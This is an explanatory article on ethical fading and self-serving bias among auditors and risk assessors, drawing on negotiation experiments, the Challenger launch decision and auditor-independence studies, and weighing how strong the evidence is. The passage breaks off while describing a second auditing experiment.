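# Ethical fading and self-serving bias in professional risk assessment and auditing

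## What ethical fading and self-serving bias are

Ethical fading and self-serving bias are two ideas from psychology about how people who mean to be honest can mislead others. Ethical fading happens when people stop noticing the moral side of a decision and see it as purely a business, technical or legal one. Self-serving bias is the tendency to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of oneself or the side one works for, usually without noticing how skewed the interpretation is. Both ideas come mainly from research on negotiation, in which psychologists, economists and lawyers wanted to know why reasonable people fail to agree and why decent people lie.

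Ethical fading and self-serving bias can also affect people whose job is to report bad news. An audit is an examination of an organisation's accounts, plant or procedures against set criteria, and it ends in a report that outsiders rely on. A risk assessment is an estimate of what could go wrong, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. In both cases, the assessor may be an outside auditor or an employee. The client, whose accounts or plant the assessor judges, often chooses and pays the assessor. This gives the assessor a reason to prefer good news, which may affect the report even when the assessor does not intend to lie.

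### Four points where a finding can soften

Suppose that a chemical plant has twelve steel storage tanks and hires an inspector to say whether corrosion has made any of them unsafe. She and the plant manager agree to leave four tanks out of the inspection because they are due for refurbishment next year. Those four are also the oldest. She then measures wall thickness at the spots she can reach from the walkway. The worst corrosion is usually at the base, where water collects, but measuring there would require emptying the tank.

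Her thinnest reading is 6.1 millimetres. The plant's own standard requires repair below 6 millimetres and the manufacturer's handbook requires it below 6.5, so the tank passes only under the plant's standard, which she uses. At the present rate of corrosion, the wall will be thinner than 6 millimetres before the next inspection, but she writes, "Localised thinning noted; monitoring recommended."

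Every number in her report is true, and she could defend each choice to a colleague without embarrassment. But she has still produced a softened finding, meaning a risk finding milder than the evidence supports. The order of the four points also matters, because care at a later point can't make up for an omission at an earlier one. For example, applying a strict threshold won't catch a problem in a tank that nobody measured.

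### Ethical fading

The term "ethical fading" comes from Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Ethical Fading* (2004), published soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a common response was to send executives on ethics courses. Tenbrunsel and Messick expected the courses to achieve little, because learning to reason about moral problems helps only people who notice that they have one. They argue that people often fail to notice because they deceive themselves, acting in their own interest while falsely believing that they kept to their principles.

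Ethical fading begins when something in the surroundings, such as a bonus or a deadline, prompts self-deception. This changes the decision frame, which is the person's usually unspoken view of what sort of decision they are making. Someone who sees it as an engineering decision applies engineering criteria and never considers moral ones.

Tenbrunsel and Messick had some evidence for the framing step from an experiment they published in 1999. Participants chose whether to cooperate in a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each person gains by defecting. Most saw the choice as an ethical one when there was no monitoring, but as a business one when a surveillance system was in place. Those who saw it as an ethical decision cooperated significantly more. This is awkward for anyone who designs inspections, because monitoring changed the kind of decision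 people thought they were making.

The 2004 paper names four enablers of self-deception. Euphemism is the most familiar, as when companies practise "aggressive" accounting or "right-size" their staff. Assessors do it too. They can call a failure such as a burst tank a "non-conformity", then an "observation", then an "opportunity for improvement", by which point readers of the report no longer picture what happened.

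The slippery slope works partly because repetition dulls self-reproach and partly because each step is small. An auditor who let a doubtful 2% overstatement through last year compares this year's 3% with that 2%, when they should compare it with zero. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" describes a similar drift, in which an organisation comes to accept known faults. So does the theory of moral seduction, which holds that conflicts of interest compromise professionals gradually and without their awareness.

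Errors about causation let people place responsibility elsewhere. People blame individuals and overlook systems, interpret causes in ways that keep the blame off themselves, and judge omissions more leniently than acts. An inspector who records a false thickness for a tank knows that she did something. But if she never asks the plant to empty the tank, she can tell herself that she did nothing, and if it bursts, she can blame the operator who was running it and the manager who agreed the scope of the inspection.

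The last enabler is called "constraints induced by representations of the self." It means that people see the world from their own position and judge their effect on others badly. For example, an inspector may have had lunch with the plant manager and know how a shutdown would hurt him, but know the people who live downwind only as a row in a table. Tenbrunsel and Messick treat any belief in one's own objectivity as self-deception. This is probably too broad, because if it holds for everyone, it can't distinguish a good inspector from a bad one.

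Neither ethical fading nor self-serving bias requires a bribe. In *Ethical Fading*, a teaching video from the University of Texas, Prentice describes an internal auditor whose boss wants the earnings figures massaged during a week of layoffs, when an employee has much to think about besides ethics.

### Bounded ethicality and the "want" self

Later work placed ethical fading within the broader idea of bounded ethicality, a term that Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji introduced in 2005. It means that people depart from their own values in systematic and predictable ways without being aware of it. The name echoes Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", his account of how limits of knowledge and attention shape decisions. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, treat fading as the central explanation for such departures.

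The model divides a decision into three phases. Beforehand, the "should" self, which is concerned with principles, predicts how the person will behave. During the decision, the "want" self takes over and asks what makes sense right now. Afterwards, the "should" self returns and remembers the conduct as more principled than it was. In January, the tank inspector would say that she'd never pass a doubtful tank. In March, with a crew waiting to restart the plant, she passes one, and by summer she remembers it as a difficult judgement that she handled properly. If the model is right, she learns nothing from the episode, and her promise for next year, though sincere, is a poor guide to what she will do.

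The evidence that fading causes the bad behaviour is weaker than the model's popularity suggests. Rees and colleagues argue largely by proposing fading as the explanation for known results. For example, Tenbrunsel found in 1998 that negotiators with a chance to win $100 misrepresented their information more than those with a chance to win $1. The larger prize may have focused their attention on themselves until they no longer noticed the ethical issue. They may also have known they were lying and thought $100 was worth it, which is how other researchers had interpreted the result.

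A 2009 experiment by Kern and Chugh provides slightly better evidence of ethical fading. Under time pressure, negotiators who faced a loss were more willing to lie and to gather insider information than those who faced a gain. The difference disappeared when they had time to think. If the lying were calculated, the difference should have remained, so the result suggests an automatic process. It still doesn't show that the negotiators had stopped seeing the ethical side of the decision.

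Rees and colleagues' example from the Madoff fraud is even harder to classify. Bernard Madoff's fund reported steady gains for some twenty years, and a trader recalled that people in the business knew such returns to be statistically impossible. "You'd stop yourself from wondering," the trader said. Rees and colleagues present this as ethical fading, but it reads at least as naturally as a decision not to look, made by someone who had a fair idea of what they would find.

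### Self-serving bias and motivated reasoning

"Self-serving bias" has two meanings in psychology. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) reviews the more common one, the habit of taking credit for one's successes and blaming circumstances for one's failures. The meaning that matters for assessors is the tendency to interpret evidence in favor of one's own side. In a classic study, Hastorf and Cantril (1954) asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to watch a rough football game between their universities and count the infractions. For each team, the other university's students counted more infractions than its own students did.

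The bias stems from motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants leads them to search for and scrutinize evidence selectively. The standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the methods that seem most appropriate. A person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and tends to use the methods most likely to produce it.

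People with a directional goal still try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't find the material for one. But the goal biases their search for that material. They recall the facts and rules that help, and don't realise that with a different goal they would have recalled others and perhaps justified the opposite. Kunda adopts the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state. The tank inspector, for example, could not have passed a tank with a hole in it, but two thresholds were available and she thought first of the plant's own. There is more room for bias when the evidence is vague and many methods are acceptable, and risk assessment tends to involve both.

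Accuracy goals help in many of the experiments that Kunda reviews. People who expect to justify their judgements to others think more carefully and are less prone to several biases. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, this worked when people knew they would have to justify their judgements before they saw the evidence, but had no effect when they found out afterwards, when they had already taken the evidence in.

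In the 1970s critics objected that a self-serving conclusion needn't come from a wish to reach it. A student who has usually done well, and who blames one bad mark on a bad exam, may be reasoning from past experience. To answer this objection, an experimenter has to give people a stake at random, so that the stake is unrelated to their prior beliefs.

### Two sides, one case file

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and several colleagues tested self-serving bias in the 1990s with a lawsuit. Two participants received the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew they had identical papers. Before negotiating, each wrote down a fair settlement and guessed how much a real judge, who had read the same material, had awarded. The judge had awarded $30,560.

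The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, making sealed offers every five minutes. Each five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, which were deducted from their real earnings at $1 per $10,000. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied. They also earned a bonus for guessing close to that award, so someone who guessed high as a bargaining tactic would lose money.

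In the early experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants', and pairs whose guesses were far apart were more likely to deadlock. But this correlation may have arisen because stubborn people both guess badly and bargain badly. So Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, while others read the file and made both estimates first, then learned their role just before negotiating. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them later.

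Both groups had the same incentives while they bargained, so incentives alone can't explain the gap. The groups differed in whether people had a side while they were reading. In his 2006 lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the economist David Autor explains the design by noting that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. He adds that the timing of the roles no longer seems to matter once the analysis allows for the gap between the two sides' perceptions, as one would expect if timing works through perception.

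In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a remedy for the bias. They ran the same case with 98 MBA students, who all knew their roles before reading it. About half of the pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two guesses at the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
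| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Telling people about the bias did not work. In related research that Babcock and colleagues describe, informed participants expected their opponent to show the bias but seemed to think themselves immune. The exercise that worked made people write down the unwelcome evidence themselves. This difference is relevant to any profession that relies on awareness training.

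The size of these effects is in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, and the effect worked through how they weighed the legal arguments, as the theory predicts. But it was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how far the new data should change a reader's beliefs, shifted most of the weight towards no effect at all. Hippel and Hoeppner call their replication successful, which seems generous. The direction of the effect held up, but the original gap between 28% and 6% is not a reliable guide to its size.

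A student playing a plaintiff is also in a very different position from an engineer inspecting a tank. According to research that Spamann (2024) reviews, real lawyers do predict outcomes that favour their own side, but lawyers partly choose their cases, so they may have been optimistic before they took on the role. Spamann also repeats a warning that being a party to a dispute differs from being an advocate in one. Stark and Milyavsky came closer to the advocate's position by randomly assigning 468 law students to represent one side of an injury claim. In this line of research, people in that role have tended to be overconfident and to hold self-serving views of fairness. An assessor is neither party nor advocate and is supposed to be neutral, which might weaken the bias or might only make it harder for the assessor to suspect.

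### How the two fit together

Ethical fading affects what a person notices, while self-serving bias affects how they weigh it. Either can occur alone. A surgeon may fully recognize the moral stakes of a decision and still overrate the evidence for her own technique. An inspector may read every gauge correctly, know that the tank is marginal, and treat what to put in the report as a contractual question.

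Kunda's account suggests why ethical fading and self-serving bias are worse together. People reason more carefully when they think an error would be serious. If the inspector thinks of the tank as "a compliance item", an error doesn't look serious, so she has less reason to check the convenient reading. Once she has settled on that reading, she no longer sees a danger that could trouble her conscience. This is an inference from two separate literatures, and the experiments above did not test it.

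Moral disengagement, a concept closely related to ethical fading, is Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards, for instance by telling themselves that everyone does it or that the boss is responsible. The usual distinction is that a person who disengages has seen the moral problem and argues it away, whereas in fading the person never notices it. The two are hard to separate in practice, because euphemism and shifted responsibility appear on both Bandura's list and Tenbrunsel and Messick's, and an outsider reading the finished report can't tell which process produced it.

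Fraud is easier to define because it requires someone to deceive knowingly, but some behaviour close to it is hard to classify. In *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin gave people a chance to cheat on maths problems. Some participants had already shown self-serving bias by rating a task they did well on as more important than one they did badly on. These participants also cheated, but only when they could pass the cheating off as unintentional. Because their behaviour depended partly on having an excuse, it would be odd to call it innocent, though "fraud" isn't quite right either.

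### Four explanations of a softened finding

Unconscious bias is one of four possible explanations when a report turns out to have been too mild. The assessor may have misreported deliberately. The client may have gone assessor shopping, choosing or replacing assessors according to the result they were likely to give. Or the evidence may have supported more than one reading, leaving room for honest disagreement, and the assessor chose the one that proved wrong.

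| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Unconscious bias | Assessors lean towards whichever side they receive at random, even in private and even when accuracy pays |
| Deliberate misreporting | The assessor's own notes, messages or raw measurements contradict the report |
| Assessor shopping | Clients drop strict assessors, and the mildness disappears when a third party allocates assessors at random |
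| Honest disagreement | Assessors who don't know who the client is differ just as widely, and err in both directions |

Shopping for a lenient inspector is the easiest explanation to overlook, because it doesn't require anyone to be biased. If ten honest inspectors differ in strictness and every plant hires the most lenient, the published findings will be lenient even though no inspector distorted a judgement. Randomly assigning inspectors is the best way to distinguish shopping from bias, but it is rare outside experiments because clients seldom give up the choice willingly.

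Other evidence is less decisive about whether an assessor lied or was biased. A back-check, an unannounced repeat measurement by a second party, can show that a report was wrong without showing why. If reports become more accurate after a regulator introduces back-checks, the improvement could mean that liars became afraid of being caught, or that biased assessors acquired an accuracy goal and started to look harder.

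Unconscious bias is also hard to establish from a single disaster. No document can prove that an assessor sincerely failed to see the truth, so investigators tend to conclude that the bias was unconscious when they find no email showing that the assessor knew. Codreanu (2026) writes in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability* that ethical failures in complex organisations rarely originate in single acts of deliberate wrongdoing. That may be true, but laboratory experiments can't establish it, because they show that a bias can occur, not how often it causes such failures.

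### How solid the research is

Behavioural ethics, the field that produced much of this work, has had a bad few years. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reporting that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign the honesty declaration at the top rather than the bottom. The idea was that signing first brings ethics to mind before the temptation to lie arises. This amounted to a cheap remedy for ethical fading, and government agencies and companies took an interest.

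In 2020 the same five authors and two others reported that they could not reproduce the effect. A year later the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in the paper's field experiment, which used car-insurance customers' reports of their mileage. The miles driven were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with none higher, a pattern no real population of drivers would produce. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denies fabricating anything.

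In 2023 Data Colada published evidence of tampering in four papers that Gino had co-authored. One was the same 2012 paper, where the suspect data came from a laboratory experiment. Journals retracted the other three. Harvard investigated, found research misconduct, and revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025. She denies falsifying data. The allegations did not concern data that Bazerman had collected, but he co-authored the 2012 paper, which contained two separate suspect data sets, and a good deal of the literature on bounded ethicality.

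The core sources here do not rest on that work. Kunda's review dates from 1990, the Babcock and Loewenstein experiments from the 1990s, and Tenbrunsel and Messick's paper from 2004. Gino and Ariely had no part in any of them, and Hippel and Hoeppner's replication is also independent. However, the 2019 article by Rees and colleagues cites three papers co-authored by Gino. It cites them for the finding that most people pick the Madoff-like fund from a list of four, the link between risk-seeking and unethical conduct, and the idea that a strong bargaining position makes people feel entitled to deceive. Gino's co-authorship doesn't make these claims false, but they shouldn't be relied on until someone else has confirmed them.

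Fraud aside, self-serving bias has stronger support than ethical fading. Many laboratories, using many different tasks, have found that having a stake in the answer biases how people interpret evidence, though it is uncertain how much this affects trained professionals. Ethical fading is closer to a persuasive description. Researchers can observe that someone behaved badly and ask afterwards what sort of decision they thought they were making, but according to the theory, that person remembers events as more principled than they were.

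## The Challenger launch and how a safety question became a management question

Writers on ethical fading often illustrate it with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. Thiokol's managers reversed that advice after a private discussion of about half an hour.

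Much of that evening is on record because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned most of the participants within weeks. It is usually called the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, former secretary of state William Rogers. Thiokol was the assessor, since it had to certify that its boosters were ready to fly, and NASA was its very large client.

### The evening of 27 January

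Each booster was built from several steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. At ignition the joint opened slightly, and the primary ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. If it moved too slowly, hot gas could blow past it and erode the rubber, leaving the joint dependent on the secondary ring. Since December 1982 NASA had listed the seal as "Criticality 1", meaning a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

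The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). When Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, heard that the company's engineers were worried, he told them to prepare a recommendation and to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering. He wanted this to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision."

At 8:45 that evening, the engineers presented their charts by telephone to NASA staff in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold hardens the rubber, so that using it to seal a gap is like using a brick instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the primary ring and blackened the grease behind it. But someone pointed out that a launch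 at 75°F (24°C) had also shown soot. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how well the cold rubber sprang back.

Lund then gave the recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, argued that the data didn't change the existing case for flying. At some point in the evening he also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, at first stood by his engineers, but then asked for five minutes off the line.

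With the line muted, Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly brought out his photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching and nobody polled the engineers.

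The managers relied partly on tests in which rings had still sealed after testers cut large pieces out of them. They concluded from these tests that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as any ring had lost on earlier flights and still work. They also expected the secondary ring to seal the joint if the primary ring failed, although NASA had classed the joint as having no back-up.

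At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out Thiokol's new recommendation, which was to launch. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Half an hour later Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the argument about the O-rings. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the official above him, knew about it when *Challenger* launched.

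### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two crews in the shuttle's 135 missions, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

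Feynman also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of engine failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers estimated a probability of failure about thirty times lower than Marshall's engineers did, so the estimates did not divide neatly between engineers and managers. The independent consultant's estimate was the highest. Self-serving bias would produce this order, but four estimates from people with different information can't establish that it was the cause.

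The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought special care might reduce the rate to 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

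### Fading that night, or drift over years

Tenbrunsel sees the Thiokol caucus as a clear case of ethical fading. The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011) quotes a passage in which she argues that calling the launch a "management decision" helped the ethics of the decision, which was about saving lives, to fade from the picture. Her co-author Max Bazerman takes a similar view. On this reading, Mason's remark about hats did damage because Lund had to ask as an engineer whether the joint would hold, but as a manager he had to weigh that question alongside the schedule and an annoyed customer.

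Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had followed the rules, and that the problem lay in what everyone had come to regard as normal. Before her years in the archives, she had expected to find that they broke rules and knowingly risked lives. She calls what she found the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for, analyse it, and judge it acceptable. Similar damage then falls within their experience, so the next damage they assess as new is slightly worse, and each step seems reasonable to them when they take it.

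If ethical fading occurred that night, the change should appear soon after the question was relabeled a management decision, and mainly in the people told to think like managers. If Vaughan is right, the paperwork should show that engineers as well as managers tolerated the O-ring damage long before then, and the caucus should look like an ordinary technical argument.

The paperwork strongly supports Vaughan. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. His project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports about it reached Aldrich's office. Even Boisjoly's main chart that evening gave reasons to keep flying under normal conditions. He objected to launching in the cold, but had already accepted a good deal of erosion.

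Feynman described the same drift. Officials had noted that the worst erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this a safety factor of three. But the designers hadn't intended the rings to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a bridge beam, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor left. He found a similar change in the rules for the main engines. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had moved to counting only a blade that broke completely, and cracks then became a maintenance problem. Drift and fading are hard to tell apart in that example, because the looser standard also changed what kind of problem people thought they had.

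Drift can't explain the reversal, however, because Thiokol's managers had the same history behind them when they opposed the launch at 9 p.m. and when they recommended it at 11 p.m. The timing fits Tenbrunsel's account better, since Lund changed his position after Mason's remark, while Boisjoly and Thompson kept theirs.

But Lund explained the change differently. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, and that on this evening "the roles kind of switched." His team was trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't. Lund said he noticed the switch only days later. Someone in that position is still thinking about whether the joint is safe but needs more evidence before he says no, which is closer to motivated reasoning than to ethical fading.

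The Commission's chapter on the decision quotes testimony in which nobody recalls anyone mentioning the astronauts during the caucus. This is not good evidence of fading, because technical language is normal at a technical meeting. Boisjoly and Thompson, the two who tried hardest to stop the launch, also argued in technical terms, from soot and sketches.

Honest disagreement also explains part of what happened that evening. It was fair to object that a warm launch had shown soot too, and Bazerman, in *Unintended Evil*, faults the engineers for organising their data badly. The Rogers Commission later compared all the flights, including the undamaged ones. Heat damage or soot had appeared at the O-rings in four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, and in every colder launch. Nobody presented that comparison that evening, though both the engineers and the NASA managers who kept asking them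 for numbers could have made it.

The Commission found that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer." Mason denied that NASA's comments had made much difference to him. If the Commission was right, the managers may have knowingly given in to the pressure, or they may have felt it only as a reason to look at the data again.

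Vaughan's account also makes it seem clearer than it is whether anyone broke a rule. Aldrich testified that managers had to bring critical problems to him. Mulloy replied that the launch had violated no launch criterion and needed no waiver, so he could resolve the matter at his own level. Both could be right about the rules, because they disagreed about whether the problem was critical. Years of accepting damage had shaped that judgement.

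Most plausibly, drift made the joint look tolerable, and pressure from the client then reversed the burden of proof. Ethical fading may have contributed, but the testimony can be explained without it.

### A weak fine changes the question

A single disaster can't show whether a new label changes what people do. Tenbrunsel and Messick came closest to testing this in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (1999), which reports three studies on surveillance and cooperation. They later used this work to support their theory of fading. Participants played managers whose industry had agreed to reduce its emissions, and each had to decide whether to honour the agreement or cheat to save money.

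The first two studies compared no penalty with a weak one, a small fine with a remote chance of detection. People cooperated less under the weak penalty, and in the second study it also caused the shift from an ethical to a business frame. Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002) add in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* that strong penalties reduced cheating, but only among people who saw the decision as a business one.

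Under the proposed mechanism, a penalty can lead people to see cheating as a financial decision, and those who do then calculate whether it pays. Suppose cheating saves a factory $100,000, the fine is $50,000, and inspectors catch one cheat in twenty. The expected fine is $2,500, so cheating pays. If the fine rises to $500,000 and inspectors catch half the cheats, the expected fine is $250,000 and cheating no longer pays. A manager who thinks she gave her word doesn't do either calculation, so the size of the fine makes little difference to her.

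In the passage about *Challenger*, Tenbrunsel says that more than 94% of those who saw a decision through an ethical frame behaved ethically, compared with about 44% of those who saw it through a business frame. She doesn't name the study there, but the figures fit this line of research. If they come from the 1999 design, they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experimenters assigned the penalty at random but not the frame, and participants who had already decided to cheat had a good reason to call the decision a business one.

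Other experimenters have avoided this problem by assigning the frame themselves. In one experiment that Kopelman and colleagues review, people first read news items about either entrepreneurial or cooperative business strategies, then played what they thought was an unrelated game about contributing to a common good. The entrepreneurial group cooperated in about 39% of rounds and the cooperative group in 75%. Rees and colleagues cite research finding that players are less generous in a game called "Wall Street" than in one called "community", even though the payoffs are identical. The University of Notre Dame's *Increasing Your Odds* describes a study in which people lied more after thinking about what a business decision involves than after thinking about what an ethical decision involves.

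The finding that labels change behaviour has held up across several experiments, though Kopelman and colleagues found no agreement about why. A label may make ethical considerations fade. But a name like "Wall Street" also leads players to expect selfishness from everyone else, and cooperating with selfish people leaves a player worse off.

The weak-fine result has less evidence behind it. The best-known parallel is a field study that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. Six day-care centres in Haifa began to charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. This matches the behaviour in the 1999 study, but Gneezy and Rustichini didn't measure how parents saw the decision. Penalties can also strengthen a norm, and in some research on conservation people felt guiltier about failing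 to cooperate when a formal sanction was in place. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the full effect, in which a weak fine changes how people frame a decision and the new frame leads them to cheat.

The link to *Challenger* is also loose, because nobody at Thiokol faced a small fine. The nearest equivalent is probably Mulloy's reliance on the launch criteria, since a list of limits makes it easy to ask whether a launch breaks one instead of whether it is safe. The 1999 experiment makes it reasonable to suspect that checklists in general have this effect, but it didn't test checklists.

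### What direct evidence would look like

Almost all the evidence for ethical fading in real risk assessments comes from looking back at decisions that ended badly. Witnesses in the *Challenger* inquiry described their thinking after seven people had died, when each had reasons to remember the evening before the launch in a particular way. Investigators also rarely question people about launches that went well, so nobody knows how often managers treated a safety question as a management question and made a sound decision.

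The Ford Pinto is another standard example, but the evidence for it is even weaker. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011) argue in *Ethical Breakdowns* that Ford's executives saw the fire-prone car as purely a business matter, because they weighed the cost of a redesign against lawsuits and deaths. But the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the famous cost-benefit memo was a submission to the federal safety regulator about fuel leaks in rollovers across all American cars, not about rear-end collisions in the Pinto. The executives may still have seen the Pinto as a business matter, but the memo doesn't show that they did.

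A better test would record what assessors notice before anyone knows the outcome. A researcher could give working engineers the same marginal test results, randomly describing the task to half of them as a safety review and to the rest as a management review. Each engineer would list every relevant consideration before making a recommendation. If fading is real, the management group should mention possible victims less often, and that omission should account for its milder recommendations. If the cause is motivated reasoning, both groups should mention the victims, but engineers with a stake in going ahead should rate the evidence of danger as weaker. To test for drift, the researcher could show some of the engineers a history of similar damage that earlier reviewers had accepted, and see whether this made them more lenient in either group.

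Researchers could also study real meetings, such as dam reviews or an AI company's discussions about whether to release a model, if organisations kept full minutes and let outsiders read them. They would need the minutes of uneventful decisions too, including those where someone raised a concern and the organisation did not go ahead.

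## Experiments on auditors judging a client's accounts

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor then gives an opinion on whether they follow accepted accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion. To study auditors' judgment, researchers could give working professionals the same set of accounts and vary only whom the professionals thought they were working for.

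### Hired by the company or by an investor

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) report three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. In the first, which tested professionals, they gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four, the world's largest accounting firms, five hypothetical cases that the rules did not clearly settle.

In one case, a chain of sports shops sold memberships that gave customers discounts for one year, three years or life. It took in $1.28 million, about two-thirds of it for lifetime memberships, and counted all of it as income that year. A cautious accountant would spread the money over the years in which members can use their discounts, but nobody knows how long a lifetime member will keep shopping. The auditors had to say whether they accepted the company's figure and what they thought it should be.

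Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the rest read that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it. Across five cases, auditors assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100 (p = .037).

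The auditors' own figures were also more favorable to the company when it had hired them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Moore and colleagues report an F value of 4.07 with a p value of .081 for this result, but in a sample of that size an F of 4.07 gives a p of about .046. The averages they report fit .081 much better, so the F value is probably a misprint.

The researchers also suspected that people find it easier to accept a doubtful figure than to produce one themselves, so they had half the auditors work out their own figure before judging the company's. The order of the two tasks made no difference, and neither did the auditors' age or experience.

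The study had no neutral group, which makes its main result harder to interpret. The auditors hired by the company may have favoured it, or those hired by the investor may have been unusually strict, since an investor who is about to buy shares has good reason to fear inflated accounts.

The participants were also unusual. All of them had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Moore and colleagues think this made the participants more suspicious than usual, which would help explain why they rejected about three-quarters of the accounts when auditors in practice approve the vast majority. The researchers find it striking that the role still had an effect, which is reasonable because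 each auditor saw only one role and so couldn't easily guess the comparison. But nine auditors asked afterwards for their answers to be left out, and with a p value of .037, a few different answers could have made the result statistically non-significant.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had already used this experiment in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article arguing that unconscious bias causes more bad audits than corruption does. Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* reported that auditors were "30 percent more likely" to approve a client's accounts. The percentages published in 2010 differ by eight points, which is a relative increase of 38%. Either relative figure makes the difference sound larger. The magazine's columnist did not dispute the bias but doubted that many accountants needed a Harvard professor to explain it.

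### A benchmark of $14 million

The five auditing cases had no agreed answers, so the first experiment couldn't show how accurate anyone's judgments were. For the second, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and the seller publicly stated what they thought the company was worth. Each agent endorsed their client's figure or suggested changes, and then the buyer and seller negotiated a price.

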